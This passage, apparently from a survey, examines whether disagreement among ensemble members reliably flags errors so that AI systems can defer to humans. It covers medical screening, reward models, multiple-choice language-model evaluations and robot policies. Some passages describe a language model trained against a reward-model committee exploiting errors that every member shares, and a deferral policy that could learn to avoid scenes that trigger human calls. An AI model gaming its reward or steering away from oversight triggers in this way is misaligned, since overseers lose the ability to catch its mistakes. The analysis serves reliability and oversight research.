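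Kirsch and Gal also measured the calibration of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 as they added test images in order of increasing disagreement. Calibration worsened even on CIFAR-10's own test images. On CINIC-10, which has the same classes but adds images from ImageNet, calibration was worse overall and deteriorated in the same way. They saw the same pattern on ImageNet and on the four kinds of image that Jiang and colleagues had used.

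The error estimate held up better than the calibration theorem meant to explain it. As disagreement increased, the gap between estimated and actual error levelled off, and actual error rose almost linearly with the estimate. So disagreement may well remain informative under moderate shift, but an engineer can't use the theorem to decide when to trust it.

### From an average to a single image

Even a perfect estimate of the error rate would not show which decisions are wrong. Suppose two networks each choose between braking and carrying on in 1,000 scenes. Each makes 100 mistakes, and they disagree on 100 scenes, as the equality predicts. Because there are only two actions, exactly one network is wrong in each disputed scene. Those scenes therefore contain 100 of the 200 mistakes, 50 from each network. Each network's other 50 mistakes are in scenes where both choose the same wrong action.

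A car that runs the first network and defers whenever the second disagrees would call the expert 100 times and prevent 50 errors, if the expert is always right. The same number of random calls would prevent only about ten. The other 50 errors would remain because the two networks agree on those scenes. The car's accuracy would be only 94.4% on the 900 scenes it handles itself, up from 90% on all 1,000 without deferral.

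With more than two classes, two networks can both be wrong and still disagree, so the undetected share can be below half. Adding more networks also helps, since a third may disagree where the first two agree. None of this can be inferred from the average rate, though. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work by Nakkiran and Bansal in which disagreement exceeded the error on a significant fraction of inputs and fell short of it on others, and the differences cancelled in the total. An engineer can use such a total to decide whether to recall a fleet, but not to determine whether a car should call a person about the scene in front of it.

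Kirsch and Gal make the related point that the disagreement rate combines ambiguity in the task with uncertainty about the model, unlike mutual information calculated from the members' full probabilities. If a single network gives braking a probability of 0.8, two actions drawn at random from its probabilities will differ 32% of the time. Averaged over many networks' votes, the disagreement rate equals the U of the committee's average vote.

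### Referring retina scans to a clinician

Medical screening is a more direct test, because the system either issues a diagnosis or passes the scan to a specialist. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect cases of this eye disease serious enough to refer. They used 35,126 training images from a US screening programme, then tested the networks on 42,670 more from the same programme and 2,929 from India, where the population and cameras were different.

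They ranked the scans by the entropy of the averaged prediction, referred the most uncertain share and measured accuracy on the rest. The ensembles had three members, and each cell gives the accuracy with no referrals, with 50% referred and with 70% referred:

| Method | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% / 95.9% / 96.5% | 86.2% / 87.6% / 85.4% |
| Dropout | 90.9% / 97.4% / 98.1% | 86.8% / 88.1% / 88.2% |
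| Deep ensemble | 90.3% / 97.2% / 97.9% | 87.5% / 92.4% / 90.1% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6% / 97.8% / 98.4% | 87.6% / 88.0% / 87.7% |
| Ensemble using variational inference | 87.8% / 95.4% / 96.7% | 87.0% / 93.7% / 94.0% |

The ensemble of dropout networks was the best of the five methods on American scans at every referral rate, so a hospital choosing by results on familiar data would have picked it. It would have been a poor choice for India, where its referrals were barely better than choosing scans at random. The variational ensemble had the lowest accuracy before referral in the United States but the highest accuracy after referral in India.

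Without referral, the deep ensemble would misdiagnose 125 of 1,000 Indian patients. If clinicians reviewed the 500 most uncertain scans and made no mistakes, they would catch 87 of these errors and leave 38. Reviewing the next 200 scans would catch only about eight more, because their error rate is about 4%, compared with about 10% for the 300 scans on which the ensemble is most confident. So the ranking finds most of the errors, but it fails among the most confident scans, which would be diagnosed automatically without review.

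The figures at the two referral rates have standard errors of roughly one percentage point, so the drop from 92.4% to 90.1% could partly be chance. But the single network has the same problem. Its error rate on the 30% of Indian scans it was most sure about was 14.6%, slightly higher than its rate on all Indian scans. No such reversal occurred on American scans, where the deep ensemble's error rate fell from 2.8% on the more confident half to 2.1% on the most confident 30%.

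Band and colleagues judge most methods to have failed in India, and describe the referrals as no better than random. That judgment depends on their measure, which is the area under the curve (AUC) for ranking diseased eyes above healthy ones, not the AUROC for errors. On the scans the deep ensemble kept, the AUC fell from 94.2% with no referrals to 67.4% with 70% referred. But at the 50% referral rate, the ensemble's accuracy was clearly better than that of random referral. Both results can hold if the kept scans include a few confident mistakes in the rarer class, which barely affect accuracy but lower the AUC sharply.

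The usual check, AUC with no referrals, would have missed the problem. The deep ensemble's AUC was higher in India than in the United States (94.2% against 90.3%), so the system would have seemed to adapt well to its new patients.

A change in severity was less harmful. Band and colleagues trained networks on scans with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 severe cases, so every mistake was a missed case. Accuracy rose steadily as the networks referred more scans. Dropout reached 100% accuracy at a referral rate near 50%, while the single network needed a rate almost 20 points higher. The smaller harm makes sense, because many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of the signs of moderate disease.

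But the ranking of the methods changed again. Variational inference, which had performed best in India, and the single network both assigned low uncertainty to many of their mistakes on severe cases. No method in the comparison was reliable under both kinds of shift, and a clinic will rarely know in advance which kind it faces.

The clinic also has to choose a referral rate. Using a curve from American patients, a manager who wants 97% accuracy would refer about half the scans. The same rate in India gives 92.4% accuracy with the deep ensemble. Correcting the referral rate requires a sample of labelled Indian scans, as does correcting the estimate of Jiang and colleagues.

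### Plain confidence as the score to beat

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) used one set of tests to compare many ways of detecting a classifier's errors. Researchers on confidence, novelty and selective prediction had mostly used separate tests, which made their methods hard to compare. The data included wildlife photographs, medical images, distorted photographs and classes absent from training. The simplest method, which uses the highest probability in the network's output as the confidence score, performed best overall.

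AUROC can be misleading in such comparisons because it can improve when a method makes the classifier worse. In the ten-scene example, suppose a new training method causes an additional mistake in scene 2 and changes nothing else. The AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.83 because the new mistake has low confidence and is easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues therefore prefer the error rate on the kept cases, averaged over all thresholds. In the example, this rises from 0.19 to 0.21, so the worse classifier gets the worse score.

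They also criticize tests that treat novelty as the target. Suppose a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears is shown an ape breed missing from its training data. If it still answers "ape", it is right, but a test of outlier detection may count the picture as one the score should have flagged. A score also does better on such a test by not flagging familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. For deferral, the score should flag the classifier's mistakes, whether the images are familiar or new.

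The strong result for plain confidence challenges the case for committees, though it does not directly test their disagreement. Jaeger and colleagues included dropout with 50 passes per image and scored it by the highest probability of the averaged prediction, the entropy of that prediction and the average entropy of the passes. None of these scores isolates disagreement the way mutual information does. Still, a committee's designers should have to show that it finds errors a single network's confidence would miss.

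The networks in these comparisons date from 2019 to 2022, and most are convolutional image classifiers. Large pre-trained models have broader training data, so a given photograph is more likely to resemble something in that data. The 2025 tests by Zhou and colleagues used such models and fit the older pattern in one respect, since the score that improved was again a confidence score.

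## Why committee members make the same mistakes

Disagreement can reveal a mistake only if at least one committee member avoids it or makes a different one. With only two actions to choose from, members who are wrong all choose the same action, so the number of mistakes that disagreement misses depends on how often all the members are wrong at once.

Suppose five members choose between braking and carrying on, and each is wrong in 10% of scenes. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong in 0.1⁵ of scenes, or one in 100,000. Now suppose half of each member's errors come from a cause that makes all five wrong at once. That cause alone makes all five wrong in 5% of scenes, or one in 20, and independent errors add almost nothing.

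If the car defers whenever any member dissents, the results are:

| Share of each member's errors with a common cause | All five wrong | Scenes deferred | Error rate on the other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001% | 41% | 0.002% |
| 10% | 1% | 38% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 2% | 34% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 23% | 6.5% |
| All | 10% | 0% | 10% |

When half the errors have a common cause, the error rate on unanimous scenes is 6.5%. That is above the 3% threshold from the earlier cost example, so a car with no other information should call a person for those scenes too. The rule also calls a person less often as it becomes less safe, because members with the same faults disagree less. Adding members doesn't remove the shared errors. With ten members and half the errors shared, all ten are still wrong in 5% of scenes, while calls rise from 23% to 40%.

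A share of one half is plausible, since the two networks in the earlier example, based on the findings of Jiang and colleagues, shared half their errors. But three more networks might not make the same errors, so an engineer can't use a pairwise figure directly in the table.

### A shortcut in every sample

Suppose every stop sign in the demonstrations stands beside a white line painted across the road, and no such line appears without a sign. A policy that stops for lines then fits the demonstrations as well as one that stops for signs. In another town, where some signs have no line, the policy that stops for lines drives past those signs without stopping. The line is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in the training data but not when the policy is in use.

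If the sign and the line always occur together in the recordings, they also occur together in every bootstrap sample, so every committee member can learn to respond to the line instead of the sign. A single recording that shows one without the other would appear in about 63% of the samples, but one recording among thousands may not change what a network learns.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It then does worse on patients who haven't been treated yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

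The same researchers trained a two-member ensemble on photographs that showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. On the worst combination of bird and background, the ensemble was right 34.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a few labelled test images to pick the better member raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so apparently neither member had learned to classify the photographs by the bird.

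### Training that favours one solution

Those photographs did show the birds, so a network could have learned to recognise them. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) attributes such failures to a simplicity bias in gradient-based training, the usual way to fit a neural network. In extreme cases, a network relies only on the simplest useful feature even when a more complex one predicts better. Training from different starting weights doesn't remove this bias, so the members of a deep ensemble can all learn the same shortcut.

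An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how strong the effect can be. Each input combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the correct label depended on the photograph. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. When the test inputs mixed digits and photographs freely, networks trained in the standard way did no better than chance, as expected if they relied on the digit and ignored the photograph.

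Independently trained networks can converge on a solution that isn't the simplest one. In one test with three input features, they all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three. If training leads every committee member to the same rule, they will make the same mistakes wherever that rule fails.

### Unfamiliar scenes that resemble familiar ones

A network that relies on one simple feature may also ignore the details that distinguish a new scene from those in its training data. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that it will then make confident predictions on inputs completely unlike that data, even when the features it ignores contradict the one it uses. Suppose every committee member recognises traffic signals only by their lit lamps. A dark signal then produces the same internal features as a road with no signal, so every member chooses to drive on.

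Members can also agree because they extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose three members use a feature z that measures how smooth and grey the surface ahead is, and their log-odds of carrying on are 2z, 3z and 4z. On a patchy road with z = 0.2, their probabilities of carrying on are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.69. A flooded road may be smoother and greyer than any in the demonstrations, with z = 5. All three probabilities are then above 0.9999, so there is almost no disagreement even though the members' weights differ by up to a factor of two.

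### Shared pretrained weights

Committees of large models often start from one pretrained network, because pretraining several takes a lot of computation. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested such a committee of reward models, which predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with its own random final layer, and the researchers fine-tuned all of its weights on human comparisons of summaries. Each member trained without a random half of the comparisons, more than the 37% that ordinary bagging leaves out.

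Gleave and Irving found that using the members' disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. To find out why, they trained another model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth when measuring the committee's error on each pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42. The committee's averaged probabilities were well calibrated, so the weak point was the disagreement score.

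They suspect that the members were too similar because all came from the same pretrained model, but they did not train a separately pretrained committee to check. They also suggest that thousands of members might be enough, since the correlation rose with committee size. This seems optimistic, because extra members make the estimate of disagreement more precise but can't reveal a mistake that every member makes.

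In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared committees of five reward models that shared one pretrained model with committees of five that did not. To build them, they pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model.

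In one test, a reward model or committee picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the pick with an ordinary summary:

| What picked the summary | How often the larger model preferred the pick |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with separate pretraining | 90% |

Sharing pretrained weights lost more than half of the gain from using a committee. The larger model that judged the results had trained on the same human comparisons as the committee members, so it might have had some of the same faults. When a different language model was the judge, committees with separately pretrained members still did significantly better on summaries than those with shared pretraining, but not on answers from a digital assistant. All the reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on familiar data, so an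 ordinary validation test would not have shown which committee was more varied.

Separate pretraining did not eliminate unanimous errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to score well with a committee, the assistant began to write about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length, and all the committee members favoured these changes. According to the researchers, training moved the outputs into regions where every member extrapolated in the same wrong direction, as in the example of the flooded road.

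Training a language model on a committee's ratings is a harsher test of the committee than ordinary driving, because the training pushes the model towards whatever all the members overrate. Road conditions don't change in response to the committee's errors. But a driving policy trained to call the operator less often could come under similar pressure, and might learn to reach scenes where the members agree, whether or not they are right.

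### Language models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models trained by different companies make more varied mistakes, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. A system that deferred to a person whenever two models differed would, on average, catch only about 40% of the questions in the first set that both got wrong.

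Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

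Shared errors also weaken a system in which one model checks another's answers and calls a person when it finds a mistake. In the same study, models acting as judges accepted wrong answers that they would also have given, so they overrated less accurate models.

Raw agreement is hard to compare across models, since two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

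similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3 = 0.813. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is 0.46. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of single answers.

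Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two benchmarks and found that, on both, models from different developers were more similar when they were more accurate. Harder questions explained little of this increase. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that switching to a quite different architecture may not be enough to make errors more varied.

Some of this agreement may have harmless causes. Some wrong options are usually more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same one more often than the random baseline implies. Mistakes in the answer key would also increase agreement. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions and every model gives the true answer there, those questions make up 10% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, but 30% for one that scores 90%. This could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy, but probably not why models from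 the same company make more similar errors.

### Training members to differ on new inputs

If the demonstrations can't show whether the sign or the line matters, one remedy is to train one member to use each. Lee and colleagues do this with unlabelled images from the new conditions. Their method, DivDis, trains several heads on one shared network to minimise

Σ_i L_i + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I_ij + λ₂ Σ_i R_i.

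L_i is the loss of head i on the labelled data. I_ij is the mutual information between the predictions of heads i and j on the unlabelled images, the number of bits of information one prediction gives about the other. R_i keeps head i from giving the same answer to every unlabelled image. The two λ values set the weight of each term.

Suppose the new town has equal numbers of junctions with a sign and a line, a sign only, a line only, and neither. If both heads predict a stop wherever there is a line, each prediction determines the other, and their mutual information I is 1 bit. If one head uses signs and the other uses lines, I is zero. Both pairs fit the demonstrations, so training favours the second pair because it penalises mutual information. Rewarding disagreement directly would be less reliable, because two heads that always gave opposite answers could both depend on the line.

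After training, the method gets labels for the images on which the heads differ most and keeps the most accurate head. On the bird photographs, this gave 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination, compared with 34.8% for the plain ensemble. For deferral, an engineer could keep both heads and have the car call a person when they differ, but Lee and colleagues did not test that.

The method needs unlabelled images in which the shortcut fails. Training on footage from a town where every sign has a line would not make the heads differ. Results were also weaker on a set of celebrity photographs, where accuracy on the worst group was 55%. Three rival methods reached 64% to 81% when the researchers could tune them with group labels, but only 24% to 41% without those labels.

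D-BAT, the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, trains separate networks in sequence. The first trains normally. The second also fits the labelled data, but for each unlabelled input it pays a penalty of

−α ln(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities of stopping and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the first network gives stopping a probability of 0.1 at a junction with a sign but no line. With α = 1, the penalty is 1.71 if the second network also gives 0.1, but only 0.20 if it gives 0.9. The second network therefore has a reason to learn about signs.

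Pagliardini and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that this method encourages networks to use different features, and they report less reliance on shortcuts and better uncertainty estimates on several data sets. The method needs unlabelled inputs from outside the training distribution. If these include many ordinary junctions with both a sign and a line, the penalty pushes the second network towards the wrong answer there, and only the labelled data counteract it.

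Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, deal with this mixture of familiar and new inputs by stopping training early:

1. Start every member from a classifier that already works well on the labelled data.
2. Give a whole batch of unlabelled images one made-up label, using a different label for each member.
3. Fine-tune each member on the labelled data plus this batch, and stop when its accuracy on held-out familiar images is highest.

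For most familiar images in the batch, the made-up label contradicts similar labelled examples, so a member takes longer to fit it. New images have no such similar examples, so the member fits their made-up labels sooner. When training stops, the members should still agree on familiar images but disagree on new ones.

In one test, the labelled data covered five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and the other five were new. The disagreement score separated new images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for a plain ensemble. At a threshold that caught 95% of the new images, it also flagged 43% of the familiar ones, compared with 61% for the plain ensemble. That rate would still be far too high for a car that had to call a person for each flagged image. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the improvement in AUROC was smaller, from 0.78 to 0.81.

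All of these members started from the same weights, so shared pretraining doesn't prevent useful disagreement if the training objective rewards it. But the unlabelled batch has to contain the kind of novelty the committee should detect. In the tests, half of the batch came from the new classes, and the evaluation used other images from the same mix. The first time a car met a dark traffic signal, its committee would not yet have been trained to disagree about one. The fixed random networks of Osband and colleagues don't need such a batch, but they can't be used to direct the disagreement towards particular conditions.

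### Varying the architecture

Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, vary the design of the members instead. They look for the M architectures that minimise

loss(average prediction of the M networks, validation data),

with each network trained separately on the training data. Since trying every combination is impossible, they train a pool of 200 to 400 networks. Starting from an empty ensemble, they repeatedly add the network that lowers the loss most.

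With ten members, ensembles found by the evolutionary version of the search misclassified 9.4% of undistorted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 9.7% to 10.8% for deep ensembles with one architecture. Under the strongest distortions, they misclassified 37.4%, compared with 41.1% for the best deep ensemble. The second comparison is fair because the researchers also used distorted validation images to choose that deep ensemble's architecture.

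Disagreement increased less clearly. Zaidi and colleagues divided the rate at which pairs of members disagreed by their average error rate. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was about 0.94 for the evolutionary search and 0.95 for one of the deep ensembles. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it was 0.77 for the evolutionary search and at most 0.75 for the deep ensembles. So the evidence that varied architectures improve predictions under distortion is stronger than the evidence that they improve the disagreement score.

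The search needs labelled validation data, which should include shifted examples if the committee is to be robust to shift. The distortions in the validation data can differ from those in the test data, and using a tenth as much validation data gave almost the same loss. But networks with different architectures can all learn to stop for the line if every stop sign in the demonstrations has one. Including some stop signs without a line in the validation set would help only if the pool already contained a network that had learned to recognise the signs.

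### When forced diversity does harm

Abe (2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* and found that encouraging members to differ often made ensembles of large networks worse, while discouraging differences was often harmless. Varying the architecture meant forgoing other gains, even when it did not weaken the individual members. Abe suggests building ensembles from more powerful, less diverse networks instead.

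The objection to training members to disagree is strongest for inputs they already label accurately. Two networks that are each wrong on 2% of familiar images can disagree on at most 4% of them, so making them disagree on more than that would make at least one of them less accurate.

DivDis and D-BAT train committee members to differ on unlabelled inputs from new conditions while still fitting the training labels. The objection then applies only to the extent that the unlabelled inputs include familiar ones, or new ones that the members would have classified correctly anyway. When members disagree on such new inputs, the policy defers to a person unnecessarily.

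If the car acts on the committee's average, a member that learned the wrong rule can make its decisions worse. Engineers could instead let their most accurate network drive and use the varied committee only to decide when to call a person. Such a member would then cause false alarms but would not affect how the car drives.

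## Tests of deferral by acting policies in unfamiliar conditions

Tests on classifiers show how well a score ranks errors, but not whether deferring helps a policy that acts. A robot sometimes recovers from a poor action and sometimes reaches a state from which even the expert can't recover. A direct test has to run the policy with the expert and measure how well they perform together.

### An expert the policy has never met

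*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for deferral when both the task and the expert are new to the policy. It builds on work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that can yield control. A policy called the novice first masters a set of training tasks alone. It then faces changed tasks, such as larger mazes, harder game levels or blocks in other colours. At every step, a separate rule decides whether the novice or the expert acts, so control can also return to the novice. The rule can use what the novice observes and computes, but not the expert's internal workings.

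The benchmark has 19 environments: three maze tasks, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. All the experts are programs. In the mazes and games, they are policies trained on the test tasks, and for the robot arm, they follow task-specific rules.

Danesh and colleagues subtract α × R̄ from the total reward for each step under expert control, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, R̄ is 0.1. At α = 0.4, a novice that hands over 50 steps then loses 2 points. At α = 1, a novice that hands over the whole task earns about zero. They score each method over a range of α values.

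Because the expert is absent during training, the researchers choose the deferral threshold by training a deliberately weak novice on a few training tasks and having the real novice stand in for the expert. They keep the threshold that works best for this pair on all the training tasks. Methods tuned this way did best in 14 of the 19 environments. That figure may overstate how well they work, because the researchers left out environments where they could not produce a weak novice of suitable skill.

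Danesh and colleagues compared several confidence-based deferral scores, such as the highest action probability and the entropy, with Deep SVDD, a novelty detector. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar states into a small sphere and scores a new state by its distance from the centre. The benchmark did not include a committee, so it provides no direct evidence about disagreement.

None of the 23 methods was best in more than three environments. Confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, at a rate tuned in the rehearsal, beat more elaborate methods in several environments.

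Random asking may have succeeded because a policy can get stuck. A novice pressed against a wall may receive the same image at every step, and if its confidence there is above the threshold, it never asks. A rule that asks on 10% of steps would call the expert after ten steps on average, and one expert action might free the novice.

Danesh and colleagues also found that choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test results brought little improvement in most environments. But a network trained to make the deferral decision, with access to the expert and the test tasks, did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. This suggests that comparing one score with a threshold is often too simple a rule, even when the threshold is well chosen. The same limitation would probably apply to a rule based on a committee's disagreement.

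### Comparing two policies along the path to an action

Many recent robot policies generate actions by flow matching. The policy draws a random point x and moves it in small steps until it becomes an action, usually a short sequence of motor commands. At each step, a network predicts a velocity v from x, the robot's observation and a time s that runs from 0 to 1. With ten steps, each update adds 0.1 × v to x.

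Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure how far two such policies disagree by comparing their velocities along this path. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the divergence between the two distributions of actions is

D(p₁‖p₂) = ∫₀¹ (s/(1 − s)) × E‖u₁(x_s) − u₂(x_s)‖² ds,

where u₁ and u₂ are the exact velocity fields and E averages over points on the first policy's path. For trained networks v₁ and v₂ and N steps, this becomes

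velocity-field disagreement = (1/N) Σ_ℓ (s_ℓ/(1 − s_ℓ)) × ‖v₁(x_ℓ) − v₂(x_ℓ)‖².

The full score averages this over several random starting points and over the choice of policy that generates the path. The weight s/(1 − s) is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at s = 0.9. Suppose the two velocities differ by 0.2 at only one of ten steps. The score is 0.000444 if that step is at s = 0.1 and 0.036, or 81 times as much, if it is at s = 0.9.

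This score is zero when both policies have learned the same mix of left and right, but high when one has learned only left and the other only right. Mutual information behaves the same way in the earlier example of the van on a wide road.

Römer and colleagues usually compare two policies fine-tuned from one pretrained model on the same data in different orders. Sharing a pretrained model made committees of reward models less varied in tests by Eisenstein and colleagues.

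To detect failures, they computed the score each time the robot generated an action and raised an alarm when the score crossed a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal calibration on 20 successful runs per task, or 10 on a real robot arm. On the real robot, they created unfamiliar conditions by adding background objects such as fruit or a pan.

The tests measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Velocity-field disagreement reached 64% on a simulated pushing task, 79% on simulated household tasks with altered scenes and 73% on the real robot, averaging 72%. The best competing method, which scores how novel the observation is, averaged 64%.

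The advantage came from fewer false alarms. Disagreement raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for the novelty score. If these rates cover the same runs as the averages, disagreement flagged about 63% of failures and novelty about 70%. Disagreement would then be the better choice when operators are scarce, but not when missing a failure is far worse than calling an operator.

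Many of the alarms based on committee disagreement also came late. Disagreement averaged only 60% on a measure that gives less credit for later alarms. An alarm just before the robot drops a bowl counts as detecting the failure, but it leaves a person no time to prevent the drop.

Using four policies instead of two raised balanced accuracy on the real robot from 73% to 78%, but it also raised the added time per decision from 89 to 251 milliseconds. A reduced calculation with two policies added 32 milliseconds and reached 70%.

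### Requesting demonstrations where policies disagree

Römer and colleagues also used the score to choose which demonstrations to request. Their method, SAVE, works in rounds:

1. Compute the disagreement for every candidate starting scene, and average it within each task to get a task score U.
2. Draw a task with probability proportional to U^τ, where τ controls how strongly the method favours uncertain tasks.
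3. Request a demonstration from the most uncertain starting scene in that task.
4. After several requests, fine-tune the policies on old and new demonstrations together, and return to step 1.

If τ = 2.5 and three tasks score 1, 2 and 4, the method draws them about 3%, 15% and 83% of the time. Drawing tasks at random keeps the method from spending a whole round on one task before the policies have learned from any of the new demonstrations.

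On three real-robot tasks, the policy averaged 47% success after 150 demonstrations chosen by disagreement, with partial credit for completed stages. Choosing the demonstrations in other ways lowered success by 8 to 25 percentage points. In simulation, selecting tasks uniformly at random instead of by disagreement reduced success by 11.1 points, while choosing starting scenes at random within the selected tasks reduced it by 3.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from identifying which tasks needed data.

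### Measuring the benefit of referral

Detecting a likely failure is useful only if the expert can do better. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tested this by referring a robot's most uncertain starting scenes to a stronger policy, the supervisor. The supervisor had the same design as the primary policy but had trained on demonstrations of every test task.

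If a score refers a share q of the scenes, let A_score(q) be the resulting success rate over all scenes, including those the primary policy keeps. The researchers compare it with random referral and with an oracle that knows afterwards where the supervisor helped most:

normalized referral area = ∫₀¹ [A_score(q) − A_random(q)] dq / ∫₀¹ [A_oracle(q) − A_random(q)] dq.

Random referral scores 0 and the oracle scores 1. A small example has four scenes:

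| Scene | Policy's success rate | Supervisor's success rate | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 80% | 80 points |
| B | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| C | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The policy alone succeeds 30% of the time. The oracle refers A and then B, which raises success to 50% and then 60%. Referring C or D adds nothing. Random referral averages 37.5%, 45% and 52.5% after one, two and three referrals, so the oracle leads it by 12.5, 15 and 7.5 points, a total of 35. A score that ranks B first and A second has leads that total 25, so its normalized area is 25/35, or 0.71.

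A score that refers D first and then A and B gets only 0.14. The policy is certain to fail on D, but referral doesn't help there because the supervisor fails too. In the cost rule, p and h are both high for D.

### Two policies against one policy's coverage

Keller and colleagues compared velocity-field disagreement with a cheaper score that needs only one policy. It measures how well the training demonstrations cover a scene, using features that the policy already computes. Their formula is the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data:

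coverage score = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z).

Here z contains the features of the new scene and Z those of the training scenes. The function k measures similarity, from 1 for identical features down towards 0, and K contains the similarities among the training scenes. λ is a small constant, and I is the identity matrix.

With a single training scene, the formula reduces to 1 − k²/(1 + λ), where k is the similarity between the new scene and the training scene. For λ = 0.001, the score is 0.001 when the scenes are identical, 0.75 when k is 0.5 and 0.99 when k is 0.1. The formula uses no actions or outcomes, so it is a novelty score. One version takes its features from the policy's vision-language network and the other from the network that generates actions.

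The test covered ten simulated household tasks with 50 starting scenes each, and the primary policy and the supervisor each attempted every scene three times. The researchers trained three sets of policies from different random seeds. They evaluated the primary policies before and after ten rounds of adding randomly chosen demonstrations. The supervisors succeeded in 78% to 81% of attempts. The primary policies succeeded in 24% before the extra demonstrations and 47% to 53% after them.

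The first column of areas averages the two stages, and the second covers only the later one:

| Score | Policies needed | Area over all scenes | Area within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Distance between two policies' actions | 2 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Entropy of one policy's actions | 1 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Coverage, vision-language features | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
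| Coverage, action features | 1 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Number of demonstrations per task | Not applicable | 0.52 | 0 by construction |

Over all scenes, the differences between disagreement and the coverage scores are small enough that they could be due to chance. Entropy did clearly worse, unlike plain confidence in the classifier tests by Jaeger and colleagues, probably because the entropy of a robot's actions mostly reflects how many ways there are to do the task.

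The last row is the most important because it shows that simply counting the demonstrations for each task did at least as well as every uncertainty score. At first, the policy had demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts on those three and almost always failed on the other seven. Any score that separated the two groups would therefore do well, and the count separates them perfectly.

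The uncertainty scores are still useful, because a deployed robot may lack information about which training task a new scene belongs to. But the test mostly measures whether a score can be used to detect a task with no demonstrations. After ten rounds, when every task had demonstrations, the area had fallen from about 0.64 to 0.31 for velocity-field disagreement and to 0.38 or 0.39 for the coverage scores.

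### Why every score did poorly within tasks

Results within a task matter more for deferral, because a car that drives the same route every day has to distinguish dangerous mornings from ordinary ones. Within a task, the best area was 0.11, and disagreement reached an area of 0.07.

Much of the difficulty in predicting success came from chance. After ten rounds, about 44% of the variation in success was between repeated attempts at the same scene, which no score computed before the attempt could predict. Another 27% to 37% was between tasks. Only 20% to 25% came from lasting differences between scenes in the same task. That share had been 3% to 7% before the extra demonstrations.

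To estimate how predictable the supervisor's gain was, Keller and colleagues ranked the scenes by the gain in one attempt and tested this ranking on the other two. Although the ranking used actual outcomes, its area was only 0.27. The best coverage score reached about 40% of that area, and disagreement reached about a quarter.

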